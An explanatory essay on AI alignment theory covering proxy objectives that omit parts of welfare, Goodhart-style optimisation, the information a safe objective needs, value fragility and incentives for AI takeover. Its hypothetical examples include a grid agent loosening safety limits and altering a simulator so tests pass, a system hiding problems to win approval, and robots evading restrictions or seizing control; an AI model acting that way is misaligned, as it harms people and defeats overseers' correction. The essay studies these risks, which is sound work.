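Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay on missing the best futures, which treats value as a product of factors, also covers how to add up goods and bads. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. On one plausible-looking view, a future falls short of this if as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bad things.

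The result concerns *bounded* views, on which the value of a future can approach a ceiling but never pass it. Such views can either subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to what remains, or apply a ceiling to the goods and a floor to the bads separately and then add the results.

For example, suppose the first unit of good achieves half the maximum value, the second achieves half of what is left, and so on, and that bads work the same way in the other direction. Compare a future that has ten units of good and one of bad with a future that has five units of good and no bad:

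| Future | Subtract first | Sum separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The single bad unit hardly matters if the view subtracts bads from goods first, but if it sums them separately, the same unit lowers the total by half of the maximum possible value. This is because the value of the goods is already so close to its ceiling that more goods would add almost nothing, while the first unit of bad still counts in full.

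Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to a civilisation spread across all 10^22 stars that humanity could ever affect. They assume that a single happy society of 100 billion people around one star would be at least halfway to the ceiling. If one part in 10^22 of the civilisation is bad, it contains one star system's worth of bads, which by symmetry is at least halfway to the floor. Even if the goods reach their ceiling, the total is at most half the maximum.

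The tiny fraction seems less strange when expressed as a number of people. If the bad star system held as many people as the happy one, it would contain 100 billion people in misery, about twelve times the number alive today.

The result depends on four assumptions. The limits must apply to the difference humanity makes, rather than to the value of the whole universe. The ceiling must be low enough that one star system can get halfway to it. Goods and bads must have separate limits of the same size. And the civilisation must be enormous, because the critical fraction is roughly the number of star systems needed to get halfway, divided by the total number. If it took 10^21 star systems to get halfway, the fraction would be one in ten.

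The result doesn't depend on bads being worse than equally large goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that the worst future would be much worse than the best one is good. If so, an even smaller share of bads would be enough to produce the result.

They think separate summing is more natural than subtracting first, but subtracting first also has a strange consequence. If millions of galaxies of good exactly offset a million galaxies of bad, the future is worth no more than extinction, yet adding one happy society around one star would make it mostly great. Both methods therefore have implications that are hard to accept, and the figure of one in 10^22 is better evidence about how bounded views behave than about how much suffering a good future could contain.

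### Which asymmetries come from narrow ranges

Two of these asymmetries follow fairly directly from the narrow ranges in steps 1 and 2 of the main argument. People die when a vital condition leaves its range, and they stay dead even if it returns. When people are already near the best value of a condition, a large change can harm them more than it can help them. The evolutionary explanation about predators depends partly on the same facts, since a single injury would matter less to an animal that could survive almost anything.

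The others would remain even if people could live in any climate and breathe any gas. Christiano's argument depends on how natural selection deals with mistaken rewards, and the psychological findings depend on how people notice and remember events. Measuring a tolerance range cannot show whether pain counts for more than equally intense pleasure, whether relieving pain is more urgent than providing pleasure, or how to add up goods and bads, because these are questions about value.

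Narrow ranges even limit one kind of harm, since an Earth that became like Mars would have nobody left on it to suffer.

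## What happens when an objective leaves out part of welfare

An AI system can damage something people need simply because its objective omits it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

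Suppose a farmer tells an AI system to grow as much wheat as possible, and the system can draw water from a river that also supplies a village. The first tenth of the river's water adds a lot of wheat, while the last tenth adds only a few sacks. Most people would stop long before the river ran dry, because the village needs the water more than anyone needs those sacks. But the objective leaves out the village's need for water, so the system has reason to take the rest even for one extra sack.

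The objective puts no limit on the use of anything it omits, so the system stops using the water only when more would no longer help the wheat, or when there is none left. This also explains why Russell wrote "often" rather than "always". The system would not repaint the barn, because that does nothing for the harvest. If the wheat grew best on half the river's water, the village would keep the other half.

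### A budget shared by four goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this observation into a mathematical model. In the model, a person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. Each state of the world consists of *L* attributes, which are numbers measuring the things the person cares about. More of any attribute is always better, but each one uses up resources, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

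The robot's objective is a proxy that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy score reaches its maximum. If the score has no maximum, the robot keeps raising it forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system, which chooses what a website's users see. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose also that none of them can fall below zero. The higher an attribute already is, the more of the 100 units it takes to raise it further. Raising one from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit, but raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

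The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Say the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. One route the system could take from there looks like this:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Welfare as a sum | Welfare as a product |
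|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 144 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 504 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 | 369 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

At first, the system uses the unused part of the budget, then takes a little from diversity and well-being, which were higher than they needed to be. Welfare rises along with the proxy until it reaches 20, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the last step, diversity and well-being each lose one point, while revenue and engagement each gain only 0.07.

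### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

The zeros in the last row follow from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1. If the proxy score rises with every attribute it includes, and the world eventually settles into a final state, then every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound.

To see why, suppose that diversity were still above its lower bound in the final state. The robot could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy score, because the proxy doesn't include diversity. This would free some resources, which the robot could use to increase revenue and raise the score. So a robot that optimises fully would not have stopped in that state.

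This proof never refers to welfare, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that anyone is harmed. If a law kept enough water in the river for the village, and the system couldn't get around the law, the village would be fine even with its water at the legal minimum.

The damage also depends on how the attributes combine. When welfare is a sum, the recommender ends 1.9 points below its starting level of 16. If the site had started with 3 of each attribute, for a total of 12, the same optimisation would have raised the total. If the designers had left out only well-being, the other three attributes would have ended at about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, which is also above the starting level of 16. With 100 attributes and only one omitted, the sum would reach 99.5% of its best possible value.

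Suppose instead that people need all four attributes, as in the earlier examples of needs that have no substitute, so welfare is the product of the four. The best state is then worth 625, and fully optimising the same proxy reduces welfare to 0. Welfare also falls to 0 if the proxy leaves out just one attribute in 100. Leaving a necessity out of an objective can therefore eliminate all welfare, even though leaving out a comfort may do little harm.

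### When the damage has no limit

Theorem 2 covers attributes that can keep getting worse for a very long time, unlike diversity in the recommender example, which can't fall below zero. Suppose that for every level of welfare *u*, however low, the set of possible states with welfare of at least *u* is *compact*, which here means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then for any *u* and any proxy that omits an attribute, fully optimising the proxy will push welfare down to *u* or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

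Whether the set is compact depends on whether gains in one good can keep making up for losses in another. Suppose a town divides 10 units of money between parks and roads, and severe neglect can make the figure for roads negative. If every unit adds one point of welfare wherever it goes, welfare is 10 whether each gets 5 units or parks have 20 and roads have −10. The town can keep moving units from roads to parks without limit and welfare will stay at 10, so the set isn't compact, and a system that maximised parks alone would do no harm however far it went.

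Now suppose the town falls short of perfect welfare by 2^−*x* points for each good, where *x* is the good's number of units. Every unit gained halves the shortfall from that good, and every unit lost doubles it. With 5 units each, the total shortfall is about 0.06. With 10 for parks and none for roads, it is about 1. At 15 and −5 it is about 32, and at 20 and −10 it is more than 1,000. The parks are already nearly perfect, so improving them further can't make up for the loss of roads. If the shortfall can be at most 1,000, neither good can fall much below −10, so the budget keeps either from rising much above 20. The set of allocations within this limit is compact, and a system that maximises parks can do unlimited damage.

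The proof of this half of the theorem reuses the trade from Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among all possible states with welfare of at least *u*. Starting from that state, the robot can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. The new state scores higher than every state with welfare of at least *u*, so its welfare must be below *u*. A robot that pursues the highest score will therefore end up in states with welfare below *u*.

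The converse of the theorem also holds. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, a robot could fully optimise some incomplete proxy while welfare keeps returning to *u* or higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain compactness loosely as the condition that a large enough change in any direction is "infeasible or undesirable". This is close to a formal version of narrow tolerance ranges, but compactness only requires the range of good states to have limits, however far apart, so the theorem doesn't show how soon harm would come. The upper limits in the model also come only from scarce resources, because nobody in it can have too much of anything, whereas a real person can have too much heat or oxygen.

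### Where the assumptions fail

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee warned that the assumptions that attributes always increase welfare and always use resources were "doing a lot of work". A hasty reader might therefore think the theorems show more than they do. Another referee thought it obvious that leaving out attributes could be harmful. Both have a point, since the proof of Theorem 1 takes only a few sentences. The model is still useful because it states exactly what must be true for an omission to be disastrous, so people can check each assumption against real cases.

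Some omitted goods help the system achieve its objective, contrary to the assumption that all the attributes compete for resources. A dairy farmer who cares only about milk still feeds the cows, because hungry cows give less of it. The cows get whatever treatment produces the most milk, which is better than the minimum but may be worse than what is best for them. They keep this protection only while the farmer depends on them, because feeding them would waste money if a machine could make milk without cows.

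Some omitted goods are also out of the system's reach. A third referee objected that AI systems do specific, limited tasks and that engineers test them before use. This described AI better in 2020 than it does now, but limits on what a system can do still make it safer. For example, a system that can adjust only a factory's conveyor belt can't drain a river, whatever its objective omits.

The model also assumes that more of an attribute is always better, which is false for oxygen and temperature. Redefining the attributes can partly fix this. For example, the model could replace temperature with closeness to 20 °C, so that more is always better. But this attribute reaches its maximum when the room is at 20 °C. A heating system can't increase it further by taking resources from anything else, so it may then leave alone the goods that its objective omits.

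Unfortunately, modest targets can also lead to extreme behaviour. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives the example of an AI system that has to make 15 widgets and loses the square of any difference from 15. If *v* is the number of widgets, its average score is

−var(*v*) − (*E*[*v*] − 15)²

where *E*[*v*] is the average number of widgets and var(*v*) is the variance, which measures how much the number varies. Ordinary good management can bring the average to 15, making the second term zero. But machines break and suppliers go bankrupt, so the variance never quite reaches zero. The system can always score slightly better by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who might get in its way.

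Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes a similar point about the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly surer. Maximising the chance of achieving even a seemingly limited goal is an open-ended task. Mickey's objective also left out other things he cared about, so the broom had no reason to hold back.

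The theorems also assume that optimisation never stops. They describe only where it ends up, and the recommender does better than its starting level for most of the way there. Two later papers find similar patterns. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger. So if stronger optimisation helps at first and then harms, there is a single best place to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can improve on the present situation if the system's capabilities are limited enough. But to find the best stopping point, the designers would have to notice when welfare stopped rising, and they left well-being out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it.

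Finally, the model assumes that a proxy either includes an attribute or ignores it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that simpler versions of human values that still respond to every attribute are just as worth studying. Suppose the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight. Each would end at about 0.7 instead of 0. Welfare would be 15.5 as a sum. As a product it would be about 25, which is much better than 0 but only 4% of the maximum. The paper also identifies a condition under which a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be catastrophic. Mistakes in how an objective measures or weighs attributes raise separate problems.

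### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two main remedies. Both still require the compactness condition, and both require that each additional unit of an attribute adds no more welfare than the last and takes no fewer resources to produce.

The simpler remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The proxy then measures how much welfare the mentioned attributes produce with the others held fixed, so any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in welfare. In the recommender example, the system would keep diversity and well-being at 6 and raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each. Welfare would be 19.5, close to the best possible 20, and the product would rise from 144 to 504.

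The robot has to preserve many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing so reliably will remain hard.

Even a perfect version of this remedy could be undesirable. One of the NeurIPS referees gives the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. By the same rule, it would stop a child from growing or a patient from recovering if the proxy didn't mention them. The remedy works as intended only if nothing changes except through the robot. The referee said that the paper hadn't really answered this objection.

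Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, suggests another reason for a machine to leave things alone. He argues that people are very unlikely to specify their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He would therefore build machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from evidence such as people's choices and instructions. Such a machine would generally avoid changing things whose value it didn't know. Nobody would have to list those things in advance, but the machine would still have to recognise that they might matter.

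### Changing the objective along the way

The other remedy is for people to check the results at regular intervals. Each time, they can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This alone guarantees nothing. Before the first check, a badly behaved robot might destroy an enormous amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. If people have to plan for the worst case, the best they can do is switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

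Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that the robot is *efficient*. It may sacrifice well-being for revenue, but it changes each attribute no more than it needs to reach its score. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the welfare gained per unit of resources used to increase that attribute slightly. At the start of the recommender example, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.25 and well-being only about 0.08, so moving resources from well-being to revenue makes people better off.

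Theorem 3 generalises this. If the proxy consists of the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, then any small change by an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises welfare. The guarantee holds only near the starting point, because sensitivities change as the robot moves resources. People therefore have to update the proxy before the robot has moved too far from that point, and they have to check more often if it changes the world faster.

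The guarantee also does not apply when the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. The recommender's proxy can include only two attributes, so whichever two the designers choose, the robot might raise them by lowering a third that matters just as much.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem in theory. People let the robot change only the most and the least sensitive attributes, here revenue and well-being, and make it hold the others fixed. Revenue and well-being would move to about 5.8 each, and the total would rise to 19.7. If people keep choosing new pairs this way, the process converges on the best possible state. But the robot must be efficient and able to hold everything else fixed.

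The referee who raised the problem of the tree also pointed out that calculating sensitivities requires knowing how each attribute affects welfare and how the attributes trade off against each other. If people knew their full welfare function, they could make it the objective. This is a serious objection to the exact procedure, but a looser version of the procedure could still help. A website's managers may notice that users are miserable without being able to write down a formula for their well-being. But they would miss harms that nobody notices, as drivers did with leaded petrol.

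People must also remain able to change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the robot must not interfere with this, but their model doesn't explain how to ensure it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) adds that the updating process can itself become a target. For example, if people keep rewarding a system for behaviour they approve of, the system may in effect be maximising their approval over the long run, and it might gain more approval by hiding a problem than by fixing it.

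### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Theorem 2 treats welfare as a number that can fall without limit, but it doesn't establish whether anyone would die. Kovarik and colleagues consider the claim that virtually any goal we might specify, if a system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the extinction-level law is true.

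They study only a weak version of it, which concerns unlimited optimisation. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster. The related series of posts *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that someone can accept the weak version and still doubt that AI is dangerous, because they think no real system will optimise that hard.

Kovarik and colleagues set out a typical argument for the law:

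1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A system with a wrongly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People might also resist, which would give the system a reason to kill them first.
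4. Restrictions on what the system may do will fail if it is powerful enough.

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot outside the circle, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

They then ask what a formal model would have to include before it could test this argument. They compare the problem to a debate about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the debate, however carefully anyone analyses it. For the extinction argument, they list five requirements:

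- The model must not treat the things people value as basic ingredients. If its only actions are "help" and "harm", it skips the problem of defining them.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle virtually anything.
- At least one outcome must represent human extinction.
- The model must include at least one feature that could let the system get around restrictions: other agents who react flexibly, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or processes its designers don't know about.
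- The modeller must have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy. Chess is a perfectly accurate model of chess, but a poor one of medieval war.

A model that meets these five requirements could still be too complicated to yield a proof. A proof also requires that excellent experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker. The real world meets all five requirements, but nobody can analyse it this way.

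Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has the opposite problem. Its proofs are short, but it represents community well-being as just one number among others, and no state in the recommender example represents extinction. In the basic version, the robot also has no restrictions to get around. The model can show how leaving out part of welfare leads to a loss, but not whether people would survive that loss.

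Kovarik and colleagues worry that this may be unavoidable. Each requirement makes a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be impossible to analyse rigorously. Experiments could help, but they might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the law were true. The threat could therefore be real even if current scientific methods can't detect it. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* goes further and conjectures that, with some caveats, the law is false in every setting simple enough for formal analysis, whether or not it is true in the real world.

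If that conjecture is right, the lack of a mathematical proof that AI could cause extinction is weak evidence that AI is safe. It isn't evidence that AI is dangerous either, because the proof would be missing whether or not AI is safe. Kovarik and colleagues think it may be possible to make progress by splitting the question into smaller ones that manageable models can answer separately.

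## How much an objective must say, and whether learning can supply it

If leaving part of welfare out of an objective can be disastrous, the obvious remedy is to include all of it. A complete objective might be far too long for anyone to write, or simple enough for a machine to learn from examples. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) calculates a minimum for the information a safe objective must contain. The result covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score a system only on the outcomes it brings about. A company that doesn't know how to cure cancer could use such an objective to reward a system for curing it, but the system could then also use methods that nobody had thought to forbid.

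### Why a clumsy robot is safer than a skilled one

If a neural network with random settings controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and stay there. It is useless, but the world around it goes on as before. Marklund and colleagues use the term *contemporary value* for the best average result a system can get with no information about its surroundings or its designer's preferences. They think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

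Now suppose the robot is superhumanly capable and has a random objective, such as a second untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would use all its abilities to produce the highest-scoring images, and a world that produced them might look nothing like ours. The *primordial value* is the best average result, judged by the designer's true preferences, of optimising an objective that contains no information about those preferences or the environment.

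In the situations Marklund and colleagues have in mind, the primordial value is close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, because nearly all possible outcomes are worth about nothing to the designer. The contemporary value can be much higher, because the world already contains much that people value and an incompetent system can't change much of it. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

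A capable agent could do much more damage. If its objective counted power cuts and the results of simulated safety tests, it could reduce power cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the software still passed. The designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two baselines. Their theorem is about losing nearly everything of value, though outcomes far worse than the primordial value are possible, for example if a system maximised the exact opposite of what its designer wanted.

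### The minimum length of a safe objective

The theorem says that an objective can keep a fully capable system above the threshold only if

*I* ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *I* is the number of bits of information that the objective contains about the designer's preferences. The *attainability*, *p*, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome has the highest chance. *D* is a divergence, which measures how far a result at the threshold is from what an arbitrary objective would produce:

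*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*a*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *a*))

The threshold is *t*, and *a* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is based on. If *t* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.001, the first term is about 4.48 and the second about −0.50, so *D* is about 4 bits.

A shopping trip shows why the formula has this shape. A woman with many allergies sends a robot to buy lunch at a market she has never visited. Only one dish in a thousand is safe for her. Picking out one safe dish takes about 10 bits, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. If she accepts success half the time, about 4 bits are enough. But if any particular dish has only a one-in-a-million chance of being on sale, naming a single safe dish is almost useless, and she needs a list of about a million safe dishes. Dividing by *p* accounts for the length of that list.

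The result therefore depends heavily on attainability:

| Attainability of the easiest outcome | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 bits | 50 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 bits | 500 terabytes |

Half a megabyte is about the length of a novel, which is very little for a description of everything that matters to people. Five hundred terabytes is a billion novels. The requirement depends much less on how rare good outcomes are than on how hard outcomes are to attain. If *a* were a thousand times smaller, *D* would rise only from 4 bits to about 9. Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain would multiply the requirement by a thousand. These figures are minimums, so an objective could be longer and still be unsafe.

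Marklund and colleagues expect that, in practice, an objective would need to contain an enormous amount of information. In their coding example, an outcome is a complete future history of everything the agent observes, including prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one such history might take terabytes, and that a useful list might need millions or billions of histories.

The estimate of terabytes for *D* is open to question because, by the paper's own account, *D* depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe that outcome completely. The woman at the market needs about 10 bits to pick out a safe dish, however long its recipe is. With a threshold of 0.5, *D* would reach a terabyte only if good outcomes were about as rare as one in 2^(16 trillion). They might be that rare if every possible string of data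 counted equally as an outcome, because nearly all such strings are noise. But counting them equally is a choice of weighting, which raises the measure problem again.

### How far values carry over from one outcome to another

The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. A designer who learned that a village of 500 contented people is good would then know nothing more about the value of a village of 501. Real preferences are much more regular, and a designer who can rely on the regularities has less to specify.

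To allow for this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in the group. At the market, the woman could ask for "any plain rice dish". If one market in a hundred sells such a dish, the minimum falls from half a megabyte to 50 bytes.

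Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much in practice. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If every market sells either all plain rice dishes or none, asking for any of them gives the robot no better chance than asking for a particular one. In that extreme case, the grouped version requires as much information as the original.

This seems too pessimistic for the conditions people care about most. A city can get clean water from a river, a reservoir or a desalination plant, and if a drought rules out the river and the reservoir, it can still use the plant. "Everyone has clean water" is therefore much easier to attain than any particular way of supplying it. The bound also depends on which group of equally good outcomes is easiest to attain. If a system could nearly always leave things roughly as they are, and all the outcomes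 in which it did so were equally good, the bound would shrink to a few bits. Such an objective might be safe, but it wouldn't lead the system to do anything as beneficial as curing cancer.

According to the theorem, the length of a safe objective depends on how broad the groups of equally good outcomes are and how reliably a capable system could reach at least one of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether the objective would be short or impossibly long. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

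### Goldilocks' Law

The theorem assumes a system that finds the best way to raise its score. With weaker optimisation, even a tiny amount of information can help. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. However few bits an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit, combined with some level of optimisation pressure, gives a better average result than the contemporary value. This requires only that the best uninformed ways of acting sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

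In the model, the system starts by choosing at random among those ways of acting and is penalized for moving away from that random choice. A number λ sets how much weight the score gets relative to the penalty. As a result, the chance of choosing a given way of acting is proportional to *e*^(λ × score). When λ is zero, all of them are equally likely, and as λ grows, the system comes closer to always choosing the one with the highest score.

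Suppose there are a million ways to run the grid's software, and the score is the number of power cuts avoided each year. Half avoid no power cuts and have a true value of 0.4. All but one of the rest repair a real fault, avoid one power cut and have a true value of 0.8. The last one disables the protective shutdowns. It appears to avoid ten power cuts, but its true value is 0 because it eventually destroys the grid.

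| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of disabling the shutdowns | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 |

Mild pressure helps because it favours the many options that repair faults, while the disastrous option is still too rare to matter. Doubling the pressure makes disaster almost certain, even though the objective hasn't changed.

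Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by penalising a language model for moving too far from the version they started with or by stopping training early. The theorem proves that a good level of pressure exists but gives no method for finding it. In this example, the best level is close to 1, and a designer who applied only 50% more pressure would do worse than by choosing at random. Limiting a system's capabilities also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues want to find ways to reduce the danger without losing those benefits. One candidate is to let the system keep learning people's preferences as it works, so the designer doesn't have to supply all the information at the start.

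### The loss of a single value

The best-known argument that an objective must be very detailed is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Critch and Krueger's Human Fragility Argument concerns the physical conditions that keep people alive, but Yudkowsky's claim would apply even if nobody needed air or water.

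Yudkowsky supports this claim by imagining minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that lacked boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another might value the feelings people enjoy, such as those of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. A third might value everything except conscious experience, and so make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third case is possible. He concludes: "A single blow and all value shatters." He adds that this is true of more than one value, but not of all of them.

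His claim allows for a very strange future. He would welcome a galaxy of beings who looked nothing like people and whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he doesn't expect such a future to arise unless something aims for it. He rejects the objection that any intelligent mind would get bored. Most minds with a goal, he argues, would explore only until they found a good option and then repeat it. He thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution, so other minds have no particular reason to share it.

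These examples resemble the product rule and, like Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, are more about missing the best futures than harming people. In the first example, someone might have a wonderful experience forever, which could be excellent on a hedonist theory of welfare.

### Faces without noses

Grace objects to this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that Yudkowsky's examples all set a whole component of value to zero, which is little evidence about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be "fragile", since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. But a machine that has learned to generate faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace suggests that forgetting boredom is a similar mistake, made by a person writing down human values from memory. Writing values down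 this way may have seemed closer to the plan in 2009.

Grace also doubts that an objective has to be exactly right. People disagree about values, and might go on disagreeing however long they thought about them. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. If an AI system's values fell within this range of variation, a future it shaped might be no worse for you than one shaped by another person. It therefore matters how close a system's values have to be to human values, and how close training can bring them. Grace thinks nobody knows how close they have to be.

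She has trouble thinking of a small error in a system's values that would be catastrophic. Neither a slightly different concept of justice nor valuing satisfaction a little too much compared with joy sounds to her like the end of everything worthwhile. Her most worrying example is a system that infers from how little people do to change the world that they want it to stay as it is, and so crushes every attempt to improve it. She makes one large exception to her optimism for scheming systems, which could have almost any values.

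Soares replied that the image a machine rates as the most face-like possible does not look like a human face. A face generator produces typical images, similar to those it was trained on. A classifier scores how much an image resembles a face, and when researchers search for the highest-scoring image, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. Defenders of Grace's analogy answered that nobody generates faces this way, and that the generators show machines can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important.

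Both points are right, but they apply to different kinds of AI. A system that imitates how decent people behave is like the face generator, and its errors should usually be small. A system that scores possible futures and searches for the highest-scoring one is like someone looking for the most face-like image. Even if its scores are accurate for ordinary futures, the search can find an extraordinary one whose score is badly wrong. Grace's analogy is therefore much more reassuring about what machines can learn than about what happens when a powerful system maximises what it has learned.

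### What counts as a small error

Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "small". An error can be small in the description of an objective, as when someone leaves out one word, or small in the scores the objective gives. Small errors in the scores are fairly harmless, provided they are small everywhere. Suppose a system scores every possible future to within 1 point of its true value on a scale of 100. If the best future is worth 90, it scores at least 89, so the system will choose a future that scores at least 89. That future is worth at least 88. In general, if an objective is never wrong by more than *e* points, the chosen future is worth at most 2*e* points less than the best one, however hard the system optimises.

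Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction in *On the fragility of values*. He imagines an objective *U* whose score is the lowest score among a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. If the designers leave out autonomy, the system has no reason to raise it above zero, so the resulting world may score zero on *U*. The designers' version differs from *U* by only one component, but it would give that world a much higher score.

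Now suppose the designers get *U* right, but the system maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* measures something useless and can add at most 1 point. The future that is best for people scores at most 1 point lower on *W* than any other future, so the system will never choose a future that is more than 1 point worse on *U*. If 1 point is a small amount of welfare, people still do well. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them, but reasonably robust once the definition is complete.

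The limit on *W* is essential, because if *W* were the number of paperclips in the universe, with no maximum, it could easily outweigh everything in *U*. Armstrong's example also assumes that the designers have already got *U* right, which is the difficult part. A machine that learns from examples may still make large errors in some cases, because its examples come from the world as it is and a strong search may lead to futures unlike any of them.

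Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that both sides left their claims incomplete. He treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome gets when the values that shape it change. This depends on which changes we consider and on the process that turns values into outcomes. The same flawed objective could be disastrous in a system that maximises it without limit but harmless in one that optimises it mildly. It also matters whether people can correct the system afterwards. Turner thinks a society that already managed recommender systems well would be less sensitive to mistakes in training them.

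The grid example fits Turner's description. Its objective has the same flaw throughout, but moderate pressure makes the grid slightly better and strong pressure destroys it. So two people could agree about the flaw in an objective but disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a single system to take over the world quickly and the other expects many correctable systems.

### Fragile values and the incentive to take over

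In 2024, Joe Carlsmith argued that value fragility is a good reason to worry about what a superintelligent system would do with the world after seizing control, but a much weaker reason to expect it to seize control.

If taking over were very easy, a system might do it for a small gain. Suppose it rates the future it would create at 100, a future run by people at 99 and a failed takeover at 0. Its values are very close to ours, but if success were certain, it would still gain 1 point by taking over. Value fragility becomes relevant when success is uncertain. The system should try only if its chance of success is above 99%, but if it rated a human future at 10, a chance above 10% would be enough.

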